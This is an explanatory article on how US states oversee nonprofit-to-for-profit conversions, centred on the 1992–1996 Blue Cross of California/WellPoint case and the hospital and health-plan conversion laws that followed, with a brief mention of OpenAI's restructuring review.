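# State oversight of nonprofit-to-for-profit conversions: the Blue Cross and hospital cases, the laws they produced, and OpenAI

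## Nonprofit assets and why health insurers and hospitals converted

In nonprofit law, a conversion is a transaction that moves all or most of a nonprofit's assets or business into for-profit use. Conversions became common in American health care in the 1980s and 1990s, when hundreds of hospitals, health insurers and health maintenance organisations (HMOs, which insure their members and also arrange their care) became for-profit companies or sold themselves to one. State officials at first let much of the wealth they had built up as charities pass into private hands. Legislatures then passed laws that require notice, official review, a fair price and, usually, a foundation to receive the money. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also began as a nonprofit. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring in 2024 and 2025, they used the older charity law that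 underlies the conversion statutes.

### Who owns a nonprofit's wealth

A nonprofit can take in more than it spends, but it has no owners to receive the surplus. It issues no stock, and its directors and executives may draw reasonable pay but have no claim on what remains. When such insiders take more than they are entitled to from a charity, lawyers call it private inurement. In exchange for these limits, government exempts nonprofits from income and property taxes and allows many of them to sell tax-free bonds and receive tax-deductible gifts. Judith Bell, co-director of the West Coast office of the advocacy group Consumers Union, argued in The American Prospect in 1996 that health-care nonprofits had grown in large part out of forgone taxes and public start-up money, along with donations and volunteer work.

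Besides the ban on dividends, a charity is subject to the charitable trust doctrine, which binds its assets to its charitable purpose, whoever manages them. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine* quotes a standard California statement of the rule from *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, where the court based it on the corporation's own declaration of its purposes. A corporation organised solely for charity holds all its assets in trust, even if its donors never specified what their money was for, and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its declared purposes.

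Under this doctrine, a charity may sell its hospital, but the trust then attaches to the money from the sale. If the charity has sold its only hospital and can no longer run one, a court or regulator applies cy pres (from the Norman French for "as near as possible"), the rule that charitable assets that can no longer serve their original purpose must go to the closest possible one. In practice, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*, a guide for community groups, a converting nonprofit must transfer the full value of its assets to another nonprofit with similar purposes. How similar those purposes must be is a matter of judgment. The economist Carl Schramm (2001) took a strict view in *Blue Cross Conversion*, a study of Maryland's Blue Cross plan for the Abell Foundation of Baltimore, arguing that money from a sale of the plan should go only to helping individuals, small groups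 and others who need a subsidy to get health insurance.

A charity has no shareholders to enforce these rules. When a board sells a company too cheaply, its shareholders can sue, so the managers selling it protect themselves by getting an outside expert's "fairness opinion" on the price, as Schramm describes. A charity's beneficiaries are patients, future patients and the public at large, and courts generally do not let a member of the public sue a charity merely as one of its beneficiaries. The state's attorney general therefore acts for them all. In California, *Government Code section 12598*, as published by Public.Law, gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. A nonprofit that wants to close must also go to the attorney general first, normally to obtain a written waiver of objections to its plans for the assets, according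 to the California Attorney General's *Dissolution of Charitable Entities* notice.

For health insurers, the reviewing official is usually the state insurance commissioner instead, though in California in the 1990s a corporations commissioner regulated HMOs. Bell called the public the "shareholder" of every nonprofit. The comparison is right about who the value belongs to, but it overstates the public's power. A shareholder can vote, sell or sue, while the public depends on one or two state offices that, according to Bell, typically lacked the staff and experience to handle such transactions.

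### What Blue Cross plans received and gave

Blue Cross began as a way to get hospital bills paid. In 1929 Baylor University hired Justin Ford Kimball, a former school superintendent, to stabilize the finances of its hospital in Dallas, where beds were emptying and patients could not pay. Kimball offered the city's schoolteachers twenty-one days of hospital care for $6 a year, paid in advance. More than 1,300 signed up at the start, and within five years the plan had over 23,000 members. This account comes from *Blue Cross and Blue Shield*, a 2007 history that Consumer Reports compiled to show that the plans were charities. It is advocacy, though heavily documented, and much of its detail comes from another history, which the plans' national association sponsored.

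Hospitals elsewhere copied the idea and extended it to networks of hospitals. Doctors later set up similar plans for their own fees under the name Blue Shield. The American Hospital Association drafted a model law that created a special class of nonprofit plan, outside the general insurance code and with "charitable and benevolent" status. By the end of the 1930s about half the states had passed enabling laws, many of which declared the plans charitable and benevolent. Texas made the status conditional, capping salaries at $6,000 a year and administrative costs at 15 percent of dues. Most of the seed money also came from charities. Of 39 plans in one early survey, 22 started with capital from hospitals, nearly all nonprofit, and six with money from a community chest or foundation. In Maryland, Schramm found, fifteen hospitals put in $1,000 each.

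The plans were also exempt from federal income tax, but under the section of the tax code for "social welfare" organisations rather than the one for charities. This distinction mattered later, when several plans denied that they had ever been charities.

In return, the plans charged everyone in the community the same price, a practice called "community rating". A plan estimated the year's hospital claims and divided them by the number of subscribers, without adjusting for age, sex or health. From the 1940s, many plans also held open enrolment, usually a period each year in which anyone could join, however ill. An insurer that accepts everyone at one price is carrying out a social policy, and for a while no commercial company wanted this business.

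### Pressures to convert

During the Second World War, when the federal government controlled wages, employers competed for workers by paying for hospital coverage, and life insurers entered the market. These insurers used "experience rating", pricing each group according to its own likely claims. A firm with young, healthy staff could leave Blue Cross for a cheaper policy, so the Blue Cross pool became older and sicker and its single price rose. Within a few years, Schramm writes, the plans had little choice but to abandon community rating, though some states still required them to act as insurers of last resort. In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programmes for the elderly and the poor, which then covered many of the people whom the plans had struggled to cover.

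By the 1980s commercial insurers could argue that the Blues no longer did anything to justify a tax exemption, and Congress largely agreed. From 1987 the plans paid federal income tax, but they received a special deduction in recognition of the community service they still performed. Consumer Reports' *Considering Causes* (2013), a paper that Consumers Union wrote around 1999, treats the change as a turning point because the plans kept the restrictions of nonprofit status after losing much of its benefit.

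HMOs went through a similar change earlier and faster. The federal HMO Act of 1973 reserved its grants for nonprofits, so founders chose that form. The federal money ended in 1983, and by the mid-1980s every state except Minnesota allowed for-profit HMOs. Nonprofits made up 82 percent of HMOs in 1981 and 26 percent in 1998, although part of that drop came from new companies that were never nonprofit.

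Hospitals faced their own pressures. In 1983 Medicare stopped reimbursing their costs and began paying a fixed sum for each diagnosis. Managed care, in which insurers steer patients to chosen hospitals and negotiate lower prices, pushed them to join larger networks. GAO's *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, cites surveys estimating that 192 of the country's more than 5,000 nonprofit hospitals converted between 1990 and 1996, over 60 of them in 1996 alone. Hiebert-White (1997), in *Hospital Conversions*, gives about 34 for 1994 and 59 for 1995, against an average of nine a year in the decade before. Bell's article gives a much larger figure of 176 mergers and acquisitions in 1994, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 192 conversions over seven years. Conversions had accelerated, but by GAO's figure fewer than one nonprofit hospital in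 25 converted between 1990 and 1996.

Blue Cross plans could not become for-profit until their national association allowed it. The association owns the cross and shield trademarks, and for decades it licensed them only to nonprofits. In June 1994, the association voted to admit for-profit members at the request of Blue Cross of California, which had already moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary. The association cited a changing market and the plans' need for equity capital (money investors provide in exchange for shares). California Healthline's *Blue Cross/Blue Shield*, summarising a report in U.S. News & World Report, dates the shift to for-profit status from that decision and puts the plans' combined assets at $75 billion. By 1996 Bell counted plans in at least 17 states besides California and Georgia that were converting or considering it. The number of independent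 plans fell from 67 in 1995 to 41 in 2003, though mergers between nonprofits account for some of the drop.

### The doubt about capital

A nonprofit that wants to grow must borrow or save its surpluses, while a for-profit rival can also issue stock and use it to buy competitors. Plans that sought to convert said they needed shareholders' money for computer systems, marketing and reserves against bad years. Some had reason to worry, since many Blue Cross plans were losing members and money by 1988, and West Virginia's went bankrupt in 1990.

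Yet Kaiser Permanente, the largest nonprofit HMO in the country, considered converting and decided against it. Its chief executive, David Lawrence, said it had adequate capital to compete without converting. Bell pointed out that most analysts thought hospitals had built too much, which is hard to reconcile with a capital shortage. Schramm found that CareFirst, the parent of Maryland's plan, held reserves about 500 percent above the regulators' minimum while looking for a buyer. Across the industry from 1997 to 2000, independent nonprofit Blue Cross plans kept 1.72 percent of revenue as profit, compared with 1.40 percent for commercial insurers and 0.84 percent for converted Blue Cross plans.

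Comparisons using those averages are tentative because the last one covers only five converted plans. Their results in 2000 ranged from a loss of 6.2 percent at Cobalt, in Wisconsin, to a profit of 3.7 percent at WellPoint, in California. Schramm repeated the analysis with data through 2002 and again found the nonprofit plans financially healthy, in a study for the Alliance for Advancing Nonprofit Health Care, which had an obvious interest in the result. These findings don't prove that conversion made a plan less profitable, but they do undercut the claim that plans had to convert to survive.

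Schramm's point about price seems stronger. Investors charge more for capital when they expect a company to perform poorly, so a struggling plan would have found equity expensive, while a thriving plan could often do without it. Schramm conceded that a nonprofit insurer had poor access to lenders, and proposed that a Maryland public agency issue bonds on CareFirst's behalf if the need arose, which would have dealt with a capital shortage without a sale.

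Managers had a more personal reason to prefer a sale. They argued that without stock options they could not share in the growth of the businesses they ran, and that nonprofits would therefore lose talent. The head of Health Systems International, the parent of a converted California HMO, received $8.8 million in 1994, while Lawrence earned $803,000 at Kaiser. Schramm found no clear relation between what health insurers paid their chief executives and how the companies performed.

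### The forms a conversion takes

A nonprofit can reach for-profit use by several routes, and each offers charitable wealth a different way out.

| Form | What happens | How charitable wealth can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | The nonprofit sells its property, name and accounts to a company for cash, stock or notes | A low price leaves the difference with the buyer |
| Merger | The nonprofit combines with a company and may cease to exist | The surviving company keeps the whole value unless it pays a charity for it |
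| Joint venture | The nonprofit puts its assets into a for-profit partnership in exchange for cash and a stake | The stake can lose value in a business that the other partner runs |
| Transfer to a subsidiary | The nonprofit moves its business into a for-profit company that it owns, then sells or grants shares in it | Investors and executives can acquire shares for less than they are worth |
| Change to a mutual insurer | The policyholders become the owners | Current policyholders acquire what earlier subscribers, hospitals and taxpayers built |

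Most hospital conversions were asset sales. In the joint ventures that GAO examined, the nonprofit commonly took cash for 80 percent of the hospital's value and kept 20 percent of the new business. In 1995, for example, Tulane University put its hospital, valued at $165 million, into a venture with the Columbia/HCA chain and received $132 million and a 20 percent interest. In all three joint ventures that GAO reviewed, some people sat on the boards of both the charity and the for-profit business, so they were responsible for both the charity's money and the venture's returns.

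The change to a mutual is easy to overlook because it involves no outside investor and no payment. Schramm describes it as transferring ownership from an "amorphous" public to identifiable policyholders, who can exchange their interests for shares if the company later goes public. Blue Cross plans in Indiana and Virginia both became mutuals before going public. Florida's plan became a mutual and declared that it would stay one, and Maryland's legislature refused to let CareFirst become one.

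The transfer to a subsidiary raised the hardest legal question because the original nonprofit continues to exist afterward. Blue Cross of California used this form and argued that it had not converted, since the nonprofit still existed and held most of the new company's stock.

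## Blue Cross of California, 1992–1996

California's regulator at first let Blue Cross move nearly all its business into a for-profit company without giving anything to charity. Within a year a new commissioner reopened the matter, and in 1996 about $3.2 billion went to two health foundations. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring cited the case about thirty years later.

### A "restructuring"

Blue Cross of California was close to insolvency when Leonard Schaeffer took over as chief executive in 1986. He cut the staff from 6,500 to 3,825 and moved the business from traditional insurance into managed care. By 1991 it was earning $159.7 million a year, according to *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history that relies partly on Schaeffer's own account.

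In August 1992 management took a plan to the Department of Corporations, the state agency that regulated HMOs. Blue Cross would create a subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and give it about 90 percent of its assets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992), WellPoint would get the HMO, the preferred-provider plan (which steers members to doctors on its list) and the dental and pharmacy plans. Together they had 2.1 million members and about $2 billion in annual revenue. Blue Cross would keep about 300,000 members, mostly in charitable programmes, and a contract to process Medicare claims. It would sell up to 18 percent of WellPoint's stock to the public and keep the rest, 80 million shares with ten votes each, giving it 98 percent of the votes. Schaeffer would chair both organisations.

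The structure let a nonprofit parent with nearly all the votes raise money from investors and keep the Blue Cross name. The national association still licensed the name only to nonprofits. Its rules also barred a plan from letting an outsider take control of it or acquire a substantial part of its licensed business, as Reed & Davidson (1999), a law firm acting for WellPoint, later explained to the Federal Election Commission.

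Blue Cross also cited this structure to argue that it had not converted. The company maintained that California's rule on giving up the full value of the assets applied only when an entire nonprofit corporation became a for-profit business, so under its reading it owed nothing.

The argument had some merit, because the nonprofit kept most of the stock and on paper was as rich after the transfer as before. But under the charitable trust doctrine those shares still had to serve a charitable purpose, and Blue Cross did not commit to spending any of the income on charity. Its executives said only that WellPoint's success could enhance the parent's charitable work. Bell of Consumers Union, which opposed the plan, thought management would use the nonprofit's remaining wealth to finance for-profit ventures.

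The department won one concession when Blue Cross, after talks with officials, dropped its proposal to give managers stock options. Officials had objected in earlier cases to conversions that quickly enriched insiders. They looked for private inurement but overlooked the charity's claim to the business itself, and they asked for nothing to satisfy it. Bell dates the department's approval to December 1992, while the company history dates it to January 1993. The Los Angeles Times still described the review as under way on December 24.

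### Five million dollars a year

WellPoint went public in late January 1993. Blue Cross had hoped for $22 to $24 a share, but demand was strong, and about 18 million shares sold at $28, raising $517 million. At that price, the 80 million shares that Blue Cross, a charity, still held were worth $2.24 billion.

Consumers Union and the California Medical Association complained that Blue Cross had used a loophole, and in April legislators introduced a bill to charge it retroactively. The medical association suggested $500 million. Gene Erbin, counsel to the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, wanted "a reasonable percentage" of WellPoint's market value, which Erbin put at $2.6 billion. Phil Isenberg, the Democrat who chaired the committee, settled for far less. In August 1993 Blue Cross agreed to give at least $5 million a year to charity for twenty years, and the bill died.

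Isenberg's deal came to $100 million over twenty years. The company history describes a lump sum of $100 million plus $5 million a year, but Bell and the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (1994) both give the smaller total. A grant-making foundation normally has to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year. One that owned Blue Cross's WellPoint shares would have had to pay out about $112 million a year, more than the twenty-year total under Isenberg's deal.

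### Mendoza reopens the case

Gary Mendoza became corporations commissioner that August and promptly asked Blue Cross for a plan to meet its charitable responsibilities under the law. In December he told the company that its deal with Isenberg was not enough. The state argued that if Blue Cross was still a nonprofit, as the company claimed, then everything it owned, including 80 percent of WellPoint, was still committed to the public, and Blue Cross had to account for the whole value.

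Blue Cross proposed to spend $25 million to $35 million on public benefits in 1994. Mendoza called this "wide of the mark by an order of magnitude" and in April asked for at least $100 million that year, plus 40 percent of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares for a new foundation. Blue Cross offered 12 million shares, or 15 percent of its holding, but argued that no statute entitled the state to any of them. On 6 May Mendoza wrote that the department had taken the first steps towards an enforcement action. By the end of May, Blue Cross had raised its offer to 22.5 percent of its holding and pledged $100 million within the year to emergency rooms, poison control centres, children's hospitals and other health causes.

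Mendoza welcomed the cash as "an important interim commitment". Harry Snyder, Bell's co-director at Consumers Union, called it more of the "same high-handed conduct". Mendoza had rejected the twenty-year promise of $100 million as a settlement of the whole obligation, but accepted the one-year pledge of the same amount as a first instalment. Later accounts, including Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, merge the two into a single $100 million offer that Mendoza refused.

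The deadlock ended in June 1994, when the national association voted to admit for-profit members. Blue Cross could now convert completely and keep its name. In September, less than two years after claiming that it owed nothing, it proposed to give all its remaining assets to a new foundation, while WellPoint took over the name and trademark. *Blue Cross Plans to Use $2 Billion for Foundation* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) valued the 80 million shares at $2.2 billion.

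Control of the foundation remained in dispute. The same 19 directors who ran Blue Cross would run it, and Schaeffer, who also sat on WellPoint's board, would be its chair. Mendoza saw a conflict of interest. Maryann O'Sullivan, a lawyer at Consumers Union, objected to the company choosing which groups deserved grants. "This is the public's money, not Blue Cross'," she said. A Blue Cross vice president answered that almost anyone on a board would have an agenda. The proposal would also have let the foundation take part in politics and pay for research useful to WellPoint, so the money might have kept serving the company even after it went to a charity.

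Many health groups still wanted quick approval. At a public meeting in December, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support*, the head of Childrens Hospital of Los Angeles said that $1 million from Blue Cross had extended a clinic's hours. A breast cancer survivor asked officials to put politics aside and get the money to patients. Mendoza was in an awkward position because some of the people best placed to speak for the public were also hoping for grants. He said the priority was "getting it right" and took another nine months.

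### The bidding and the failed merger

Blue Cross wanted to value WellPoint at its stock price, a little over $27. The department insisted on a "market assessment", which meant inviting offers for the company. Schaeffer thought this was wrong, but WellPoint did not sue, because a case would probably have lasted years. In March 1995 Blue Shield of California, a separate nonprofit insurer, bid $45 a share, or $4.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint, Health Systems Expected to Announce Deal* (1995). The buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts had proposed $35 to $40. Blue Shield then raised its bid to $4.8 billion.

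WellPoint turned down Blue Shield's $4.8 billion offer and agreed to merge with Health Systems International, the parent of Health Net. That deal kept Schaeffer as chief executive, while Blue Shield's plan gave him no management role. A source close to WellPoint told the Los Angeles Times that Blue Shield had no committed financing, which would have been a good reason to refuse, but another source said Blue Shield could easily have arranged it. Mendoza urged WellPoint to reconsider. If Blue Shield could have paid, the charity's 80 percent share would have been $3.84 billion, more than the public eventually received.

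Mendoza approved the Health Systems merger and the charitable plan on 8 September 1995, on condition that the foundations stay out of politics and loosen their boards' ties to WellPoint. The merger collapsed in December because the two chief executives fought over who would run the company. The foundations' funding was part of the merger agreement, so they lost it.

Commissioner Mendoza maintained that Blue Cross's debt had never depended on the merger. Without the deal, the company's responsibilities "will remain unmet", Mendoza said in the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*, and it would have to propose another way to pay. Isenberg asked the attorney general and Mendoza to sue for the full amount if necessary, and suggested that Blue Cross's directors might be personally liable. That worried some of the 18 directors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Directors May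 Force Vote on Ouster of Chief*, eight demanded a special meeting, and critics on the board wanted Schaeffer removed from it so that the nonprofit could make its own decisions.

In February 1996 WellPoint filed a plan that needed no merger partner. On 20 May Blue Cross merged its remaining business into WellPoint, and its wealth went to two new charities, the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation.

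### What the $3 billion counted

The sums changed with the terms and WellPoint's share price. The table uses a price of $27 per share for the April and May 1994 proposals.

| Date | Terms | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | Isenberg's deal: at least $5 million a year for 20 years | $100 million in total |
| April 1994 | Mendoza's demand: $100 million in cash and 32 million shares | $1 billion |
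| May 1994 | Blue Cross's offer: $100 million in cash and 18 million shares | $590 million |
| September 1994 | Blue Cross's plan: all 80 million shares | $2.2 billion |
| September 1995 | The plan tied to the merger: $1 billion in cash, the rest in shares of the merged company | $3.2 billion to $3.3 billion |
| May 1996 | The completed conversion: cash and WellPoint stock | $3 billion to $3.2 billion |

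Bell's figure of $3.3 billion for the foundations' endowment matches the 1995 plan, which consisted of $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares of a merged company that was never formed. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) valued the plan that replaced it at about $3 billion. Under the new plan, WellPoint would pay $10 in cash on each old share and exchange every three old shares for two new ones. Blue Cross would receive $800 million and about 53 million new shares for its 80 million old shares, and WellPoint would also pay for Blue Cross's remaining commercial business. Most of the endowment was therefore stock, whose value kept changing. Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* gives over $3.2 billion as the total of all Blue Cross's assets. Governing's figure of more than $4 billion is what the endowments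 had grown to a few years later.

### Why Blue Cross paid

Governing attributes the result largely to the company's political mistakes. When a leading legislator wrote a bill on the financial accountability of nonprofit directors, WellPoint said he did not understand the market. It then annoyed Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join an insurance purchasing pool he was promoting. These mistakes probably lost WellPoint political help in avoiding an obligation to the public. Georgia's Blue Cross plan had friendlier legislators, who passed a law in 1995 that helped it argue it owed the public nothing.

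Consumers Union had opposed the restructuring in 1992 and lost. After Mendoza reopened the case, it and its allies sent letters of protest, administrative petitions and legal analyses, and the doctors' association, a nurses' association and the Service Employees International Union joined them. Most of this account comes from Bell, who helped run the campaign and had reason to rate it highly. The order of events supports a more modest claim, that the same group failed with one commissioner and succeeded with the next, and that its objections to the foundation's board and political powers appeared in Mendoza's conditions.

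As Governing says, the law supported Mendoza's position, but the law had been the same in 1992. Blue Cross disputed the state's authority but chose not to litigate, so no court ever ruled on whether the original restructuring created a debt. The case is therefore better evidence of what a determined regulator can negotiate than of what a judge would have ordered.

The most important change was probably that Blue Cross needed a second approval. While it was content with its 1993 structure, Mendoza could only threaten action over a transaction the department had already cleared, and the company offered less than a quarter of its shares. A full conversion required Mendoza's consent and clearly fell under the rule that Blue Cross had earlier argued its way around. Within four months of its last partial offer, the company offered its whole holding.

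WellPoint's general counsel told Governing that charitable interests were "the beneficiaries of our good performance". This is partly true, since the plan had nearly failed in the 1980s and a bankrupt insurer would have left nothing for charity. But Blue Cross's WellPoint shares were already worth $2.24 billion in January 1993, seven months before it agreed to pay $100 million over twenty years. Growth after the stock sale accounts for less than a third of the final $3.2 billion. In any case, gains that managers make with a charity's assets belong to the charity. The payment also did not cripple the company, which became the country's fourth-largest health insurer as its stock price tripled.

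### What other states copied

California's legislature wrote much of the settlement into law in 1995, before the money was transferred. The statute exempted applications filed before 16 May 1995, and Blue Cross had filed its plan in 1994. The main provisions, as printed in Justia's *2009 California Health and Safety Code* (2009), address the disputes of the previous three years. A nonprofit health plan needs approval before it transfers a substantial amount of its assets to a for-profit business, even if the nonprofit survives, and the regulator may treat several smaller transfers as one. The fair market value of the transferred assets must go to charity. The regulator must consider market evidence of that value and whether to take part of the payment in stock.

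The law also requires the receiving charity to be independent of the plan and its directors. The regulator must hold a public hearing and release the documents at least a month beforehand. The applicant pays for the state's outside experts, so an agency that could not otherwise afford an investment bank can hire one.

Officials and consumer groups in other states followed California in challenging deals that regulators had already approved. Missouri's Blue Cross plan had put about 80 percent of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, much as California's had. When regulators tried to recover the charitable assets, the plan sued them and lost, and a settlement gave a new foundation stock that was later worth about $400 million. In Georgia, nine consumer groups sued after the state had approved a conversion, and won a foundation worth $70 million to $80 million. According to Consumer Reports,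 Kentucky's attorney general sued in 1997 over a 1993 merger and obtained $45 million. By then Consumers Union was working with another advocacy group, Families USA, on conversions across the country, so campaigners elsewhere could easily draw on its experience, though California's example was not the only cause of these challenges.

States were less consistent about requiring plans to pay their full value. Virginia accepted $175 million for its general fund. Wisconsin's plan gave $250 million to two medical schools, with early support from the governor and the attorney general. North Carolina's plan hired a former aide to the governor and sought a bill to let it convert without paying anything. Public-health groups delayed the bill until the attorney general and the insurance commissioner took an interest, and the law that passed required the plan to give its full value to a health foundation.

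Hospital conversions produced similar laws. Isenberg, who had by then left the legislature to practice law, compared them in a talk published as *Structuring Health Insurance Markets*, using a 1998 survey of 14 states. All 14 required a hospital to notify the state, 12 required a public hearing, and 10 required approval from a state agency or the attorney general.

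## What the conversion laws require

When Blue Cross of California restructured in 1992, few if any states had a law written for nonprofit conversions. By August 1997, 24 states and the District of Columbia had one. Nearly all the laws apply only to health care. They differ on who decides, how much of the nonprofit's value must stay in charity and whether anyone may refuse a deal.

### How the statutes spread

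GAO's 1997 study covered 14 hospital conversions between 1993 and 1996 in six states that had no conversion law at the time. Attorneys general reviewed nine of the deals under older law. The other five went through without their review, including two in Louisiana, where the attorney general had no authority to review them. Nine of the 14 hospitals held no hearing or open forum before the sale. Hospital boards told GAO that they themselves represented the community.

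GAO took its count of 24 states with conversion laws from a national organisation of state legislatures. The laws it lists for Florida, Illinois, Indiana and North Carolina govern the sale or lease of county or city hospitals, so a strict count would be closer to 20. GAO tracked whether states required advance notice, approval by a state official, and public disclosure or a hearing. Only 15 of the 24 states, plus the District, required all three, and six states did not require an official's approval.

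*Conversions* (2003), compiled for campaigners by the advocacy group Community Catalyst, lists laws in 27 states and the District of Columbia. It omits four of GAO's states and adds seven, including Maryland, Massachusetts and New York. More recent figures are less reliable. The Urban Institute's *Requires Notice or Oversight* lists 32 states, but its entry for Iowa is a general rule on filing corporate documents. The list is also undated, though the institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* published its legal compendium in 2016 and updated it in 2019. About 30 states is a fair guess for today.

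### The model acts

Legislators had two texts to work from, a model act by Consumers Union and Community Catalyst and a 1997 resolution by the National Association of Attorneys General that contained six guidelines. Both call for advance notice to the attorney general and the public, and for safeguards against insiders or the buyer profiting at the charity's expense. The resolution calls for the parties to pay for the whole review, while the model act charges them only for public notice and access to records.

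The consumer groups' act went further than the resolution on most other points. An attorney general could approve a conversion only after finding that it would not reduce the availability of health care. The attorney general could subpoena documents and witnesses, and generally had to decide within 90 days. The charity that received the money had to publish annual reports. The resolution had no equivalent provisions.

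GAO found criteria similar to the model act's in the laws of at least six states and the District of Columbia. The model act and these laws may have influenced each other, since California passed its hospital law in 1996 and Consumers Union had been fighting over conversions there since 1992.

By 2003 the campaigners had seen how companies interpreted loosely drafted laws. The District's law protects "charitable assets, if any", and according to Community Catalyst, the local Blue Cross plan took the last two words to mean that a nonprofit might have none. Community Catalyst's *A Conversion Model Act* (2003) is therefore more detailed. It covers any transfer of 10 percent or more of a nonprofit's assets, counting transactions within a five-year period together. Policyholders, consumer advocates and community representatives can join the proceeding as parties and cross-examine witnesses. The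 act also requires a second public hearing after the state's experts have reported, so that people can comment on the valuation.

Both of Community Catalyst's texts concern hospitals and health insurers. Consumer Reports' *A Model Nonprofit Conversion Act* (2020) is much broader, defining a nonprofit as any corporation formed or operating for charitable or public benefit purposes. Under the model act, a nonprofit's conversion would need the attorney general's approval if the assets were worth $5 million or more.

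### California's hospital law, step by step

California enacted a statute on health plans in 1995 and one on hospitals in 1996. The hospital statute, sections 5914 to 5926 of the California Corporations Code, took effect in January 1997. The attorney general's regulations, in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 999.5*, contain most of the detailed rules.

**Who must give notice.** Any nonprofit corporation that operates or controls a hospital or similar facility in California must notify the attorney general and get written consent before it enters into an agreement. This applies even if the corporation comes from another state or the facility's licence is suspended. The law covers sales, leases, exchanges and options. It also covers transfers of control, including any arrangement that shifts voting control of the board, so a hospital could not escape review with the argument that Blue Cross used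 in 1992.

Parallel sections apply to transfers from one nonprofit to another. Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013) describes how attorneys general had already been moving into that area by using charitable trust law to hold nonprofit hospitals to their missions.

The law applies only to deals involving a "material amount" of assets. Under the regulations, a deal qualifies if it affects more than 20 percent of the value of the nonprofit's health facilities, disposes of a facility worth more than $3 million, or involves a general acute care hospital of any value. A chain with $1 billion of facilities must therefore ask permission to sell one worth $4 million. If a nonprofit splits a deal into pieces to avoid review, the attorney general treats them as one transaction.

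Transactions in the ordinary course of business are exempt, and a nonprofit can request a waiver for other transactions. The attorney general must refuse the waiver if any factor considered in the final decision makes a full review necessary.

In its application, the nonprofit must explain why its board wants the deal and include the proposed contracts, the valuations, the board's minutes, rival proposals, and any documents on why it excluded other possible buyers. It must also describe five years of charity care, its plans for the proceeds, and any financial benefit to directors, executives or doctors. These documents are public unless they contain trade secrets or the public interest in confidentiality clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. The nonprofit must send the public documents to the attorney general on a CD-ROM, and must post them on its website within 24 hours of filing.

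The attorney general has 90 days to decide and may extend the deadline once, by 45 days, for specified reasons, such as getting expert advice or reviewing a health system that serves several communities. But the 90 days begin only when the applicant has supplied everything the regulations require, and the attorney general and the applicant can agree to a longer extension.

**The public meeting and the impact statement.** Before deciding, the attorney general must hold at least one public meeting in the facility's county, with at least 14 days' notice. For a general acute care hospital with more than 50 acute care beds, the office must also prepare an independent health care impact statement. Smaller facilities need one if there is a fair argument that the deal could significantly affect access to care. The statement estimates the deal's effect on emergency and reproductive services, charity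 care, patients on Medi-Cal (California's Medicaid programme) and staffing. It considers alternatives, including closure, and recommends ways to reduce the harm. The office must release the statement at least ten days before any public meeting on it.

Two outside reviewers of GAO's 1997 report doubted the value of this openness. They warned that public involvement could lower a hospital's price or expose trade secrets, and one preferred an attorney general's review with an independent valuation. California requires both public involvement and official review, and lets applicants withhold trade secrets. The concern about price is harder to dismiss, since a buyer who reads the seller's valuation learns how little the seller might accept. But the buyer has normally agreed to a price before the file becomes public, so the risk arises mainly if there is a second round of bidding.

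**Experts.** The attorney general can hire consultants without competitive bidding, and the nonprofit pays the reasonable costs of both the consultants and the attorney general's office. The charity therefore pays for a review meant to protect it, but an error in the price of a hospital could easily cost it more.

The code lists ten factors for the attorney general's decision. Four concern money: whether the terms are fair to the nonprofit, whether the price is fair market value, whether the parties have manipulated that value downward, and whether any private person will receive improper gains. Two concern the charitable trust: whether the use of the proceeds is consistent with it and whether the deal would breach it. The other four are the effect on health services, the effect on "cultural interests" that the facility serves, the public interest, and whether the applicant has provided enough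 information.

The code defines fair market value as the most likely price in an open, competitive market where both sides act prudently and knowledgeably and there is reasonable time to find buyers. The regulations add the effect on competition and the nonprofit's independence after the deal as factors to consider. A for-profit buyer may not control the proceeds by creating a foundation or appointing the nonprofit's directors. This rule addresses an issue that delayed the Blue Cross settlement. A deal also counts as private inurement under the regulations if it violates a separate California law. GAO describes that law as barring board members who negotiate a conversion from taking pay from the buyer.

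The attorney general can consent, refuse or consent with conditions, and may consider any other factor that seems relevant. No factor has a fixed weight. But the attorney general must refuse a deal if the seller restricts the medical services that the facility can offer or, with narrow exceptions, if a director has a material financial interest in the deal.

The law gives one elected official, the California Attorney General, broad discretion over a small number of cases. When proposing changes to the regulations, the Attorney General estimated that fewer than six facilities ask for consent in a typical year.

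### The 2017 amendments and after

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 651* (2017) made the main changes to the hospital law since its early years. It extended the deadline from 60 days to 90, brought in facilities with suspended licences, required notices in the main languages spoken at the facility, and added the factor on cultural interests. A new section confirmed that the attorney general can enforce conditions in court and recover legal fees. The code does not include the bill's alternative wording, which would have extended review to assets left over when a hospital closed its emergency department, but only if a companion bill also passed.

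The central provisions, *Corporations Code section 5914* on who must give notice and *Corporations Code section 5917* on the factors, still had their 2018 text in September and July 2026 respectively. Recent legislation across the country has focused on buyers. Mondaq's *Healthcare and Private Equity Transactions Continue to Be Under State Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes laws enacted in 2025 and bills proposed in 2026. Many give attorneys general more power and treat private equity ownership as a reason for closer review. Such a law can apply whether or not the seller is a charity, but only in health care.

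### Other designs

| Law | Nonprofits covered | Who must approve | Treatment of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (1996) | Hospitals and similar facilities | Attorney general | Fair market value is a factor; proceeds must suit the charitable trust |
| North Carolina (1998) | Blue Cross and similar plans | Insurance commissioner, and attorney general for the foundation's terms | 100 percent goes to a new foundation |
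| Arizona | Health-care entities | Nobody | The parties explain their plans at a hearing |
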